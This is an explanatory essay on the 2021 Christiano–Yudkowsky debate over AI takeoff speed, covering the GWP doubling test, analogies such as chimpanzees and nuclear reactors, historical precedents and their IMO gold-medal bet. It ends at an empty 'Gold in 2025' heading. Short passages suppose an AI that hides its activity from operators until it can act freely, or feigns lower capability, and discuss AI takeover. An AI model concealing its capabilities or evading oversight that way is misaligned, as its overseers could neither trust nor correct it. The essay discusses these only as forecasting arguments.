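# The 2021 debate on AI takeoff speed and how its predictions turned out

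## The debate of 2021 and the people in it

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level usefulness to far beyond it. Researchers who expect a takeoff have long disagreed about whether AI will improve steadily and measurably, affecting the whole economy along the way, or whether ordinary life will continue until a sudden jump. In the autumn of 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, well-known proponents of the gradual and sudden views respectively, debated the question in a chat room and tried, with limited success, to turn their disagreement into predictions that later events could test.

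### From 2008 to 2018

The debate began before modern language models existed and before Christiano joined it. In 2008 Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist and co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), debated the economist Robin Hanson in front of thousands of blog readers. Hanson expected AI to change the world as agriculture and industry had, through many inventions over decades or centuries, each building on the last. Yudkowsky expected that once researchers had built something like a human mind, more computing power and the AI's own contributions would make it superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any human. He thought this might take from a few hours to a few years, depending on when one starts counting.

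Hanson also thought that the first human-level AIs would be uploaded human brains. Machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain uploading, and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander's summary of the later debate on his blog Astral Codex Ten, treats Hanson's position as less relevant for that reason. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that events from 2015 to 2020 had favored his side of his old argument with Hanson even more than he had expected, and he counted this misjudgment as his own error. Christiano replied that, to the extent that anyone could draw predictions for those years from Yudkowsky's views, those predictions had been more wrong than right.

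By then Christiano was the leading gradualist. He had worked on AI safety at OpenAI and in 2021 founded the Alignment Research Center, a small research group. His case rested on his February 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018), which contrasted fast takeoff, a breakthrough within a small group, with a continuous acceleration spread more widely. He thought the real disagreement was about the years before anyone builds a very powerful system. He expected weaker AI to have already transformed the world by then, while the opposing view was that the world would still look much as it did in 2018, except that someone would be about to gain a decisive advantage.

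### The conversations and their cast

On 14 September 2021 Yudkowsky read through the essay and posted his reactions, section by section, on a Discord server, starting shortly before five in the afternoon. Christiano joined at a quarter past ten, and the two argued until after midnight. More exchanges followed in October and November, and MIRI published the logs between November 2021 and February 2022 as the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*. The logs are hard to read because the speakers were typing in real time and often discovered several screens later that they meant different things by a word.

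Richard Ngo, a researcher at OpenAI, had talked with Yudkowsky first and asked him to respond to Christiano's essay. Ngo was the optimist of the group. Issawiki's *Late 2021 MIRI conversations*, one reader's notes on the series, reconstructs his case roughly as follows. AI takes over more and more tasks before it is fully general, some of these systems misbehave in ways nobody can dismiss, and the United States and China respond by restraining development elsewhere. This hope depends on a continuous takeoff, because the misbehaviour has to come early enough to learn from.

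Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, moderated that conversation and pressed the participants to identify their main points of disagreement. One was whether AI too weak to be frightening could end the period of acute danger, and another was whether the world would spend years with such AI and learn from it. According to Issawiki, Yudkowsky doubted both and Ngo was inclined to accept both.

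Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, wrote the "biological anchors" forecast, which uses biological benchmarks such as the brain to estimate how much computation transformative AI might need and when it will become affordable. Yudkowsky rejected the method. According to Astral Codex Ten, that dispute reflects the same disagreement he had with Christiano, over whether progress comes from more of a known ingredient or from the discovery of a missing one. Carl Shulman, a researcher long associated with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Rohin Shah of DeepMind both debated AI progress with Yudkowsky from positions nearer to Christiano's. Shah doubted that general intelligence differs in kind from what neural networks were already doing.

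### The doubling test

Christiano defined "slow" and "fast" takeoff in terms of gross world product (GWP), the world's total annual economic output, so that both sides could check which had happened. Takeoff is slow if GWP doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. It is fast if the one-year doubling, or the end of human control, comes without an earlier four-year doubling. He expected the same pattern at other scales, such as an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

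If output doubles in *T* years at a constant rate, the yearly growth rate is 2^(1/*T*) − 1.

| Time to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 25 years (roughly the present pace) | 2.8% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

Growth need not be constant. Output also doubles over four years of 12, 16, 21 and 28% growth, and if it doubled again in the fifth year, the takeoff would count as slow. Four years at 2.8% add up to less than 12% growth, so a doubling in the fifth year would count as fast. The four-year doubling has to be "complete" before the one-year doubling begins, because any four-year window that included that year would show a doubling too.

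"Slow" is therefore a strange name for a world economy growing at 19% a year, several times faster than it grows now. Christiano at first said the threshold would break any plausible historical precedent. A reader then pointed out that the research group AI Impacts had found two apparent precedents in a long-run data set, both around the agricultural revolution. In each case, output appears to have doubled over one period without first doubling over a period four times as long. Christiano accepted the correction, though he was sceptical of the underlying numbers.

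Christiano also argued that a slower takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner. If superintelligence arrives in 2040 either way, world output might double between 2034 and 2038 in a slow takeoff, and AI would have remade whole industries by 2039. In a fast takeoff, 2039 would resemble 2021 with better software.

Yudkowsky called this phrasing disingenuous. He objected that the date at which superintelligence becomes reachable depends on how one believes machine intelligence grows, and that people who expect gradual growth usually also expect superintelligence later. He would draw the slow curve as starting to rise a little before the fast one peaks and reaching its own peak some time afterwards, so that, seen from 2021, slow takeoff puts the large effects further off. Each man was right about the comparison he had in mind, since Christiano was looking back from a fixed date for superintelligence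 and Yudkowsky was looking forward from the present.

The word "slow" has troubled gradualists too. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* discusses a later model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who considers "slow takeoff" a misnomer. He predicts about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman systems within another year. Such progress would be continuous but still extremely fast.

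### What each thought likely

Christiano gave fast takeoff, as defined by his own test, about a 30% chance, and gave the more extreme world that Yudkowsky described 10 to 20%. He said the second figure was similar to what he gave other strange futures, such as one in which explosive growth never comes.

Yudkowsky described a scenario but gave no probability for it. On his "mainline", the course of events he found most natural, the world economy keeps growing at about 5% a year (his rough figure, which Christiano corrected to 3 or 4%) until everybody falls over dead within seconds, with no period of spectacular growth beforehand. If an AI that consumes the solar system in a few days counts as the first one-year doubling, he was happy to argue that no four-year doubling would come before it, a conclusion he called "massively overdetermined". The AI's development could take longer than the few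 seconds in which everyone dies. In November he described AI research finding a crucial missing piece, after which progress might at first be slow enough that humans still had to push it along, before it became self-reinforcing.

Christiano hedged more than Yudkowsky, so being wrong would count less against him. Christiano gave a slow takeoff a 70% chance and a fast one 30%. Suppose, for illustration, that Yudkowsky gave them 5% and 95%. A slow takeoff would then favour Christiano by a factor of fourteen (70% against 5%), while a fast one would favour Yudkowsky by a factor of only about three (95% against 30%).

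Onlookers' views fell between Christiano's and Yudkowsky's. Astral Codex Ten reported that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave Christiano's version of events a 69% chance, down about 4% after the debate. A survey under the published transcript used a scale from 1 for Christiano to 9 for Yudkowsky, and the median answer moved from 5 before reading to 7 after. The survey is weak evidence even of opinion, because it had only 35 responses, from people who had finished a very long document consisting largely of Yudkowsky's arguments.

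### Timelines, shape and danger

Much of the confusion in the logs comes from three similar questions. One is about timelines, or when powerful AI will arrive. Yudkowsky pointed out that the doubling test contains no date, so output could start its four-year doubling in 2025 and finish in 2029, and the takeoff would be slow and very early. He asked Christiano whether his forecast would change if "all hell breaks loose" in 2025 instead of 2055. Christiano replied that he would not have much confidence in his own forecast in that case, because important assumptions behind it would already have failed. A person's answers to the questions can therefore still be related, even though the questions are logically separate.

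The shape of takeoff concerns the path to that arrival. The two imagined worlds of 2040 have the same timeline and differ only in that one has a four-year doubling beforehand.

A third question is how dangerous the result is. Yudkowsky gave the clearest example. He imagined a group using a persuasive language model on Twitter to win voters and politicians over to open borders and more housing, and these policies double world output over four years. That meets Christiano's test, but a more powerful AI follows and everyone still dies. Christiano insisted that he was predicting continuous growth in AI capabilities, and that this didn't imply that AI was safe or that the risk would emerge gradually.

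The shape of takeoff still matters to anyone trying to prepare. According to Astral Codex Ten, a slow takeoff gives people time to test AI systems slightly below human level and governments time to act, although many competing companies and states then share control of the outcome. In a fast takeoff, the technical safety work has to be finished in advance, without trial and error, and whoever builds the first such system may control the outcome alone. Some readers found the slow takeoff more frightening, because no plan would survive years of upheaval and comparatively stupid systems might do fatal damage along the way.

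### Why bets were hard to find

Christiano offered to bet on practically any question in AI, science or technology and let Yudkowsky pick the subject. He said he was tired of hearing that events such as the success of the language model GPT-3 had surprised people with his views, when nobody had written down beforehand what either view implied.

Both men forecast the near future by extending existing trends. Yudkowsky summed up his own story as business as usual until the world starts to end sharply, and Christiano's as smooth growth until smooth growth ends the world, so the two stories predict the same headlines for most of the time they cover. Commercial success also separated their views less cleanly than Christiano had hoped, because Yudkowsky expected regulation and slow-moving institutions to keep even excellent AI from showing up in economic output figures. Yudkowsky was confident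 about what happens after AI passes a critical threshold, but he mostly professed ignorance about the years before it. He said that he would have no right to be very surprised if OpenAI's programming model Codex stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two.

Even a very uncertain forecaster can be scored if he gives probabilities. Christiano suggested that they collect five startling events to which Yudkowsky gave, say, a 20% chance and he himself gave 5%. If none of the five happened, and the cases were independent, Christiano would have assigned that outcome about 2.4 times the probability Yudkowsky did. That would earn him a little more than one bit of credit (a forecaster earns one bit by giving twice the other's probability to what happens). If exactly one happened, Yudkowsky would have assigned that outcome about twice Christiano's probability. The scheme is fair and needs only a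 few questions, but it required Yudkowsky to name the startling events in advance, and he held that the future is mostly too hard to predict for that.

Bets on the economy had a different defect. Christiano proposed betting on whether world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe, and he thought such growth very likely. Yudkowsky agreed that it would look like the beginning of Christiano's story if AI had clearly caused it and it wasn't just a rebound from a pandemic. But Yudkowsky could win the bet only if the world ended first, and Christiano conceded that this left Yudkowsky no way to collect.

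In early November, Yudkowsky and Christiano spent days working out whether a new research result was a jump. EfficientZero, a program that learns Atari video games, had reportedly done so with 100,000 frames of play. Yudkowsky, who had seen a figure of 200 million frames for DeepMind's earlier MuZero, said the result, if true, falsified Christiano's view as applied to current AI. The essayist Gwern Branwen then estimated the real gain at about fourfold over a version of MuZero that needed fewer frames. Christiano guessed that successive years of work on this problem had brought improvements of roughly four, two and four times, which made the newest one fast but unremarkable. Within two days Yudkowsky agreed that a fourfold gain over two years did not challenge Christiano's view, and later that month he granted him a point, which both accepted was small. The size of the gain was still not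 settled, and Christiano's answer depended on how many people had been trying to improve that particular score, which neither of them knew.

The only clear-cut disagreement was over whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. It arose in the comments under the published September transcript.

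## Why one side expected smooth progress and the other a sudden jump

Christiano based his forecast mostly on economics: what people will pay for, how much they will invest, and how quickly the easy gains run out. Yudkowsky relied mostly on his view of intelligence. He thought it had thresholds that nobody could predict from investment trends.

### A slightly worse system first

Christiano started from a familiar observation about engineering, that if somebody can build an extremely capable AI in a given year, somebody could probably have built a slightly less capable one a year earlier. He argued that the earlier system would already bring almost as much growth and military power, so the world would be in upheaval before the better one existed. He applied the same reasoning to investment. If a company can raise a large sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier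 somebody should have found it worth raising half as much to train one that merely transformed the world, because it would earn enormous profits in those six months. He thought even a runaway process should have a slower forerunner. If some system could improve itself to superintelligence in a day, then a system built years earlier could have done it in a month and would have got there first.

Yudkowsky accepted that there would be a forerunner but denied that it had to have much effect on the world. The first nuclear reactor was almost self-sustaining an hour before it became self-sustaining, and this gave nobody a year's warning. He argued that a precursor with nineteen of the twenty necessary insights does not have 95% of the later system's ability, or even 10% of its effect. He asked where to find the earlier company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has a tenth of Amazon's market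 value, or the cryptocurrency that came a year before Bitcoin with nearly all the same ideas and a tenth of the transactions.

These business examples are weaker than they look, because market value depends on beating rivals. A shop that is 5% worse than Amazon may fail even though its customers would have lost little by using it. Christiano's claim was about what the earlier systems could do. Yudkowsky had a better example from AI, in which an ability improves smoothly but behaviour changes suddenly. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators has good reason to do nothing suspicious, because they would catch it, but once it can hide everything, it is free to act.

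### Crowded fields

Christiano argued that sudden leaps happen where few people are trying. When a large laboratory takes an interest in a task where a lone programmer holds the record, it can easily make big improvements. As spending rises, researchers use up the easy improvements, and progress becomes the sum of many small ones. A single project may still improve suddenly by adopting a trick it had missed, but the leading projects will already be using that trick. Christiano expected spending on AI to grow until the supply of skilled people was the main limit on it, well before any takeoff.

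One reader of the transcripts split the argument for smooth progress into two claims. The first is that a measure improves more steadily when people put more effort into improving it, as long as that effort grows steadily. The second is that people will put that effort into making AI capable before it can do anything decisive. Another reader offered Sputnik as a counterexample to the first claim. Both superpowers badly wanted to send payloads farther, but the satellite still looked like a large jump on that measure.

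Yudkowsky mainly attacked the second claim. He said Christiano's picture leaves no room for what the investor Peter Thiel calls "secrets", things that somebody could find out but that few people yet know. In that picture, nobody can put a billion dollars into the right approach before anyone else has put in a hundred million. Yudkowsky compared this to a world where mRNA vaccine factories stood ready before Covid-19 because investors had already worked out what they would be worth. He thought that inventors in the real world often succeed with approaches close to, but different from, the ones being funded, and that a trillion dollars could go into AI research without much of it going into the approach that matters. He allowed that powerful AI might come from an approach many people were already pursuing, but he expected everyone to die in that case too.

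Christiano doubted that the decisive technology could be so isolated. He argued that a technique that greatly helped with general problem-solving should also help with the things people already do with machine learning, so they would notice it and pay for it. His expectation of smooth progress depended on investment also growing smoothly, and he said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if research spending jumped from $100 billion in all of history to $1 trillion in a single year.

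### Twelve months, six months, three months

Christiano also expected that at the crossover point, when AI contributes as much to AI research as humans do, AI would be doing that research about as fast as they were. If the AI community was doubling the quality of its systems every year or so, AI would take over the work when it could double their quality about as fast. He could not see why AI should lag far behind until it could double its own abilities in ten seconds. He compared this with human culture, which he thought overtook biological evolution when the two were changing people at similar speeds.

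A simple equation shows what he meant. Let *x* be the quality of AI. Humans improve it at a constant rate *h*, and AI improves it at a rate *rx*, proportional to its own quality. The total rate of progress is *h* + *rx*. At the crossover point *rx* equals *h*, so progress is twice as fast as it would be with humans alone. Before then *x* grows almost linearly, and afterwards its growth gradually becomes exponential, with no sudden jump. When a reader proposed a model of this kind, Christiano said it was the right sort of thing to discuss, but he expected the later growth to be faster than exponential, with each doubling taking less time than the last.

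His own example had doublings that took twelve months, then six, then three. Suppose the productivity of AI research follows that pattern. After 21 months it has risen eightfold. The next doublings take six weeks, three weeks and so on, and the whole series adds up to:

12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 ÷ (1 − ½) = 24 months.

By the tenth doubling, productivity has risen about a thousandfold and less than a day of the two years remains. Chip factories, power supplies and slow experiments would interrupt the doublings long before productivity became infinite. But even this gradualist scenario puts most of the change in the last three months.

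The result depends heavily on how much each doubling shortens the next. Every case in the table starts with a twelve-month doubling, and only that ratio changes.

| Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings | Time for the whole series |
|---|---|---|
| half as long | 24 months | 24 months |
| 20% shorter | 54 months | 60 months |
| the same | 120 months | no limit |
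| 10% longer | 191 months | no limit |

Two opposing effects influence that ratio. Smarter researchers find improvements faster, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Astral Codex Ten described the idea of an intelligence explosion as the assumption that the first effect is stronger. Christiano also assumed this, which is why even his "slow" takeoff is fast.

Yudkowsky did not accept the measure. When asked whether one could measure how fast AI researchers make progress, he asked what would go on the vertical axis. He also saw no reason for AI to pass through a stage of doing half the research. Scott Alexander thought this implausible in his summary of the debate. He guessed that interns in some laboratories do much of the work but still need a brilliant professor for certain problems, so there must be levels of intelligence that suffice for two-thirds of research but not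 for all of it. His later Astral Codex Ten article on Davidson's model describes a gradual handover of that kind, in which the early stages take slightly less time than one would naively expect and the later ones much less.

Even if the handover inside the laboratories was smooth, world output could still fail the doubling test. Christiano said that if takeoff turned out to be fast, he would still expect roughly this sequence, but with investment in AI research still below 1% of the economy. Output would then not have time to double over four years. He also thought a sudden takeoff very likely if people for some reason refused to let AI speed up AI research and then changed their minds.

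### Chimpanzees

Yudkowsky often cited human evolution. He said chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human "brain tech" but less than 10% of the environmental impact. Natural selection had added relatively few genes between the two species, yet humans gained mathematics, metallurgy and spaceflight, none of which their ancestors had practised. He concluded that a fairly small change to a brain can open up many new abilities together, and he saw no reason why AI researchers could not stumble on a similar change.

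Christiano admitted that the case was awkward for him, but answered that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not for scientific ability. Chimpanzees gain little from designing tools or passing on knowledge, so simple changes that would have made them much better at these things could go unused for a long time. AI companies do aim at usefulness and would look for such changes from the start. Astral Codex Ten compared evolution to a company that keeps improving its products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When somebody finally sets one up, sales jump suddenly, but only because the chief executive had neglected something obvious for years.

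Christiano also concluded that the first general AI should be weaker than a human, because if generality is valuable, designers will accept a slower or more expensive system to get it early. Yudkowsky called this very plausible but thought it did not help, because somebody would see the exciting result and give the system a hundred times more computing power, an option no chimpanzee ever had.

He also replied that evolution had selected humans for chipping stone axes and outwitting one another, not for building nuclear plants, yet the resulting brain could also do nuclear physics. He took this as evidence about intelligence itself, regardless of what evolution was selecting for. He granted that people deliberately seeking generality should expect a somewhat different curve from the one evolution followed.

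The comparison between humans and chimpanzees shows that a small change in design can have very wide effects. It is much weaker evidence of how long thousands of engineers, testing their systems every week, would overlook such a change. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander tried to estimate how long the equivalent jump in AI would take. Humans and chimpanzees split from their common ancestor seven million years ago, out of some 500 million years of animal evolution. The same fraction of the history of AI, counted from 1955, is about one year. That would be too short for a four-year doubling, but Alexander called the comparison "very very unlikely and forced", and after the debate he thought the chimpanzee argument deserved little weight.

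### The reactor

Christiano held that an AI mediocre at improving itself would come before one that was great at it. Yudkowsky answered with nuclear physics. In a reactor, each splitting atom releases neutrons that may split others, and the multiplication factor is the average number of new splittings that each one causes. If the factor is 0.999, the reaction dies away. If it is 1.001, it grows. After 10,000 generations the level of activity, as a multiple of where it began, is

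0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.00005 and 1.001^10,000 ≈ 22,000.

The two factors differ by only 0.2%, but one outcome is nearly 500 million times the other. Yudkowsky concluded that a smooth improvement in design can push a feedback process past a threshold, beyond which it behaves completely differently.

Alexander objected that AI has no equivalent of the neutrons a reactor loses. Below the threshold, a chain reaction dies out because too many neutrons escape or are absorbed by something other than fuel. An AI keeps the improvements it finds, so any AI that can go on finding them is already "critical" in a sense, however slowly it does so. But each improvement is harder to find than the last. In the table above, a ratio of exactly one separates the series that finishes from the series that never does, which brings back a threshold like Yudkowsky's.

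Even so, crossing the threshold has little visible effect at first. After 100 generations, the two reactors are at 0.90 and 1.11 times their starting level, and the enormous gap takes 10,000 generations to appear. If a generation lasts a fraction of a second, they all pass before anyone can react. If it lasts a year, or even a week, people have plenty of time to notice. The analogy is therefore of little use unless we know how long a generation of AI will last when it crosses the threshold. Christiano expected generations to pass at close to the pace at which humans were already working.

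Yudkowsky saw no reason for AI to progress at a human pace. In a 2013 paper quoted by Astral Codex Ten, he considered whether computer chips would keep improving on their usual schedule of about eighteen months if minds a million times faster than ours were designing them. Such minds would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, so they would hardly need another eighteen months for the next chip. This is a good reason not to extend human trends past the arrival of such minds. It leaves open whether AI will first pass through stages where it thinks twice as fast as we do, then four times, which is what Christiano was arguing about.

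### Why early AI might not show up in GDP

Yudkowsky had a separate reason to doubt the four-year doubling, which would apply even if AI improved smoothly. He thought law and bureaucracy held back the economy more than a shortage of ideas did. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, and the rest of the delay came from testing and approval, so an AI that did the design in an hour would save almost no time. Governments that wanted to double output could open their borders and let people build houses, but an AI that built houses would face the same prohibitions as a human builder. He therefore expected small improvements in AI to do little for growth until an AI was powerful enough to ignore governments, and by then it would be too late to measure growth.

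Christiano replied with a list of things to build: factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment, and power lines. Some countries might refuse to build them, but he thought it unlikely that every country would. Yudkowsky pointed out that the whole developed world already rejects open borders without needing an agreement to do so.

Deceptive AI could also slow economic growth. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a system that intends harm and expects to be strong enough in a year. Until then, it would benefit from seeming less capable, so output would grow more slowly than the technology allowed. The arguments about regulation and deception shield Yudkowsky's view from the economic evidence as much as they support it. If GDP stays on trend, the reason may be regulation, concealment, or that the AI isn't very useful yet.

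### The disputed precedents

Yudkowsky's favourite recent example of a sudden jump was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Christiano compared it with the earlier trend, in which Go programs had gained about one stone (the unit of handicap in Go) a year since 1980. The version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui was close to that trend. It was four or five stones stronger than the best programs of 2012, and about one of those stones came from extra computing power. DeepMind's later versions ended up much further ahead, some 3,200 points above the 2012 programs on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. At the old rate of 200 points a year, that gain would have taken sixteen years, but it took about five. Christiano's best guess, after allowing for hardware and inflated ratings, was that DeepMind had finished about ten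 years ahead of the trend.

That is a bigger break than he first suggested, when he estimated five or six years. Yudkowsky also overstated the surprise. He remembered expert forecasters giving AlphaGo a 20% chance against Lee Sedol, but a reader found that two forecasting sites had given it about 65% just before the match. The real surprise had come earlier. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that programs might need another decade to beat the world champion, but they needed only two years. The two men nearly agreed on the cause, which was that few people had worked seriously on Go before DeepMind put a well-equipped team on it. Christiano inferred that such leaps would become rare as much more money went into AI, while Yudkowsky thought that even a well-funded field has many areas as neglected as Go had been.

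Yudkowsky and Christiano had less to say about AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Yudkowsky stressed that, unlike its predecessor, it could begin to replace other methods of finding those shapes, and that it shocked specialists who had already seen the predecessor. Christiano didn't know how many people had been working on the problem or what the program was good for, and he guessed that its economic value was fairly small. Yudkowsky also thought that it had made little difference outside the laboratory by then. Its developers Demis Hassabis and John Jumper have since shared a Nobel Prize in Chemistry, which suggests that its scientific value was considerable, but it is harder to say whether Christiano was right about its economic value.

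The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 is the clearest example of a threshold. Their earlier prototypes did not fly at four-fifths of its speed. Christiano replied that the Flyer had to become much better before it was important, and he thought this was why so few people had been working on it. He said flying became an industry as the aeroplane improved. The first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, also fits his reply, since it produced about half a watt on the day it started up.

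The atomic bomb is harder to reconcile with Christiano's expectation of smooth progress. He placed it further towards Yudkowsky's end of the spectrum than almost anything else. But he noted that it came out of a huge programme in a country responsible for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions, and that making bombs a significantly cheaper means of destruction would have taken several more years and tens of billions of dollars. He considered the bomb the outer limit of what was plausible, while Yudkowsky expected AI to go beyond that limit. Yudkowsky said he would not have been so much more worried about AI than about nuclear weapons if he had thought the two were just alike.

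### Counting the jumps

AI Impacts tried to avoid relying on favourite examples by studying many technologies in the same way. In a project that Katja Grace wrote up in 2020, the group took measures such as the speed of travel, the size of ships and the power of explosives, and recorded the best value reached at each date. It then calculated how many years of progress at the earlier rate each new record represented. Across 37 trends, it found ten events that clearly represented more than a century of earlier progress on at least one measure, and 53 smaller or less certain jumps.

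The ten large jumps include the first atomic bombs, the telegraph cables under the Atlantic, the steamship *Great Eastern* and a ceramic that superconducts at unusually high temperatures. Such jumps are unusual, and ten in 37 overstates how common they are because the group had gone looking for suspected jumps.

Several of these jumps also depend on which measure one picks. In energy released per unit of weight, the atomic bomb equaled about seven thousand years of earlier progress in explosives, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in energy per dollar. The *Great Eastern* was far larger than any earlier ship, but it lost money carrying passengers. These cases support Christiano's view, because he was predicting usefulness. The cables support Yudkowsky's view better, because people cared a great deal about sending messages quickly, and a cable that stops 95% of the way across the ocean can't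 carry any.

The same group's two apparent exceptions to the doubling test came from a separate analysis of long-run world output. The output data combine many estimates of ancient population with an assumption that income per person hardly changed, and Christiano expected later revisions to make the accelerations less sharp.

### Where a field begins and ends

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, raised a more basic problem: whether a field is crowded depends on where one draws its boundary. Few people were building heavier-than-air machines when the Wright brothers began, but more were working on flight if balloons and airships count. A start-up that beats large companies may have been the only one working on its particular problem, but one of thousands working on software. After a sudden takeoff, she said, a defender of Christiano could always explain that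 AI as a whole had been crowded but "Technology X", the new method behind the jump, had not. Because the rule can be defended this way after any outcome, it predicts very little.

Another reader answered that the choice of boundary is part of the prediction. The narrower the boundary, the jumpier progress should look, because a broad field averages out the leaps in its many parts. On this view, anyone worried about a project that could rival the rest of the world should look at progress on the scale of trillions of dollars, and by 2021 no start-up had reached a trillion dollars within ten years. Kosoy found this helpful but only partly convincing, because a few innovations matter so much more than all the others that averaging does not remove every jump. The Manhattan Project, for example, may have been a small step for military technology as a whole, but it still had an outsized effect.

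She also distrusted using economic data to settle a question about computer science. If physics had allowed a particle collider to destroy the Earth, economic history could still have looked much as it does now, and it would have been odd to take comfort from the collider's small share of world GDP.

Christiano replied that if technologies like Kosoy's Technology X were common, they should appear regularly in the history of solar panels, rockets and semiconductors. He thought that in these fields, a new approach usually starts out worse than the old one. In a small field nobody pays attention until the new approach takes the lead, but in a big one investors put in money well before then, so an observer can track both approaches and estimate when the new one will overtake the old. Kosoy partly agreed. She too thought that new ideas usually change the rate of progress rather than producing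 an instant leap, but she pointed out that advance warning comes from watching a technology mature into a product, and an AI might be dangerous while still a laboratory prototype. Their timelines were fairly close. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that AI would look fairly different within twenty years and unlikely within five. Kosoy did not expect a Technology X in the next year, but would not have been very surprised by one in the next ten.

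## The bet on gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for the best school-age mathematicians. Each country sends six contestants. On each of two days, they have four and a half hours to solve three problems. The problems come from algebra, geometry, number theory and combinatorics (the study of counting and arrangements), and each is worth seven points. Problems 1 and 4 are usually the easiest, and problems 3 and 6 the hardest. About 8% of contestants win gold, according to Google DeepMind (2025). The contest suits a bet on AI because the problems are new every year, so nobody can train a system on the answers.

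### From 1% to 8%

The subject came up almost by accident in the comments of November 2021, when Christiano predicted that companies would collect much larger data sets of human behaviour, but did not expect theorem proving to work as well. Yudkowsky replied that he might be more optimistic than Christiano about theorem proving. He did not expect it to be profitable, but he could imagine spectacular demonstrations.

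Christiano meant to forecast by drawing roughly straight lines through the results of GPT-f, an OpenAI language model that wrote proofs a computer could check. On that basis, he thought IMO gold was significantly more than five years away. He guessed, with almost no thought, a median of programs solving a tenth of IMO shortlist problems in five years, excluding geometry and three-variable inequalities because they are easy for machines.

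Yudkowsky thought the existing algorithms looked odd, as if researchers had yet to find the equivalent of the tree search that made AlphaGo possible. He said he would not be surprised at all by a run of shocking headlines about theorem proving in 2023, followed by IMO gold in 2024. He asked Christiano to say in advance whether this would count against his view. He could imagine Christiano explaining afterwards that researchers had just moved to a model a hundred times larger, in a field where little money had been spent before.

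Christiano answered that he saw about a 1% chance of gold in 2024. He soon raised this to 2%, and gave a chance of less than 4% by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance by the end of 2025 at 16% or more, and admitted that the size of the gap between their estimates made him nervous.

Christiano had competed at the IMO in 2008, but he made these first guesses without looking at any problems. He then looked up recent exams and medal cutoffs, and saw that four or five solved problems can be enough for gold and that some years' problems happen to suit machines. He raised his probability of gold to 8% and put 4% on an AI solving the hardest problem. At the time, Metaculus forecasters also put the probability of gold by 2025 at about 8%, and their median date was 2039.

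Christiano wrote up the predictions in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, after OpenAI had published new work on formal proofs. He invited Yudkowsky to name a figure above 16%, which would have put more credit at stake for both of them, but in the end he treated Yudkowsky's prediction as exactly 16%. Some readers thought both men's probabilities were too low. One gave 30%, and another guessed that most people working in deep learning would give a higher probability than Yudkowsky did.

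### What would count as gold

Yudkowsky and Christiano borrowed most of their terms from the IMO Grand Challenge, an existing competition for AI developers. To count, a system had to attempt a contest held from 2022 to 2025, exist before that contest, and work within the contestants' time limits. The Grand Challenge also required developers to release their AI as open source before the first day of the contest. Yudkowsky refused to bet on that, because a company could easily have a capable system and keep the software to itself, and Christiano did not insist.

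That concession decided the bet. Manifold, a forecasting site where people trade with play money, later ran a separate market titled *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal on it?* (2025). It required only that some outsiders could run the system, a much weaker condition than open source, and it still resolved NO on 29 July 2025.

The main prediction market, Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, was to resolve YES if either Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Before the 2025 contest, Christiano explained there when he would concede. The AI could write formal proofs or ordinary mathematical prose. It needed enough completely correct solutions to reach the gold cutoff, with no partial credit, and it had 4.5 hours for each day's problems. It could generate many candidate proofs and select one to submit, but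 its makers could not run it a hundred times and report the best run, or adjust it after seeing the problems. He would accept a company's own marking if it looked defensible.

Christiano also clarified that he had meant a system that existed before the contest began, whereas Yudkowsky had spoken of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025. He said he would have given about 10% instead of 8% if companies had been allowed to attempt the 2025 problems until December. Traders worried that a late attempt would be impossible to judge, since solutions appear online within a day or so of the contest and a newer model might have been trained on them.

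Manifold also briefly offered a version of the market with cash prizes. It voided that version on 9 December 2024, telling traders that the resolution criteria were too loose for a cash-prize market. The cancellation did not affect the bet.

### One point short in 2024

Google DeepMind made the first serious attempt in July 2024, using two systems described in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. AlphaProof, which wrote proofs in the formal language Lean, solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem. Neither solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 out of 42. McKay's *Google DeepMind's AI Scores Silver at International Math Olympiad* gives the cutoff for gold as 29.

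A single extra point would not have settled the bet, because the systems needed up to three days for some problems. People also had to translate the problems into Lean first. Some readers suspected that the translation had given away the answers, because the Lean version of problem 6 contained the number the contestants were supposed to find. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who had helped mark the solutions, explained that AlphaProof had found the number by itself. It had generated several hundred guesses, ruled out many with simple counterexamples, and worked through the short list that remained.

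Christiano had said in advance that a silver medal would neither change his mind nor earn Yudkowsky any credit. He put the chance of bronze or silver at perhaps 20%, much higher than the chance of gold. He later called the 2024 result a good match for his expectations. He had imagined a traditional theorem prover that could solve the two easiest problems, as well as geometry, functional equations (where the unknown is a function) and a few other mechanical types. He thought this would be enough for gold in 10 to 20% of years.

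### Gold in 2025

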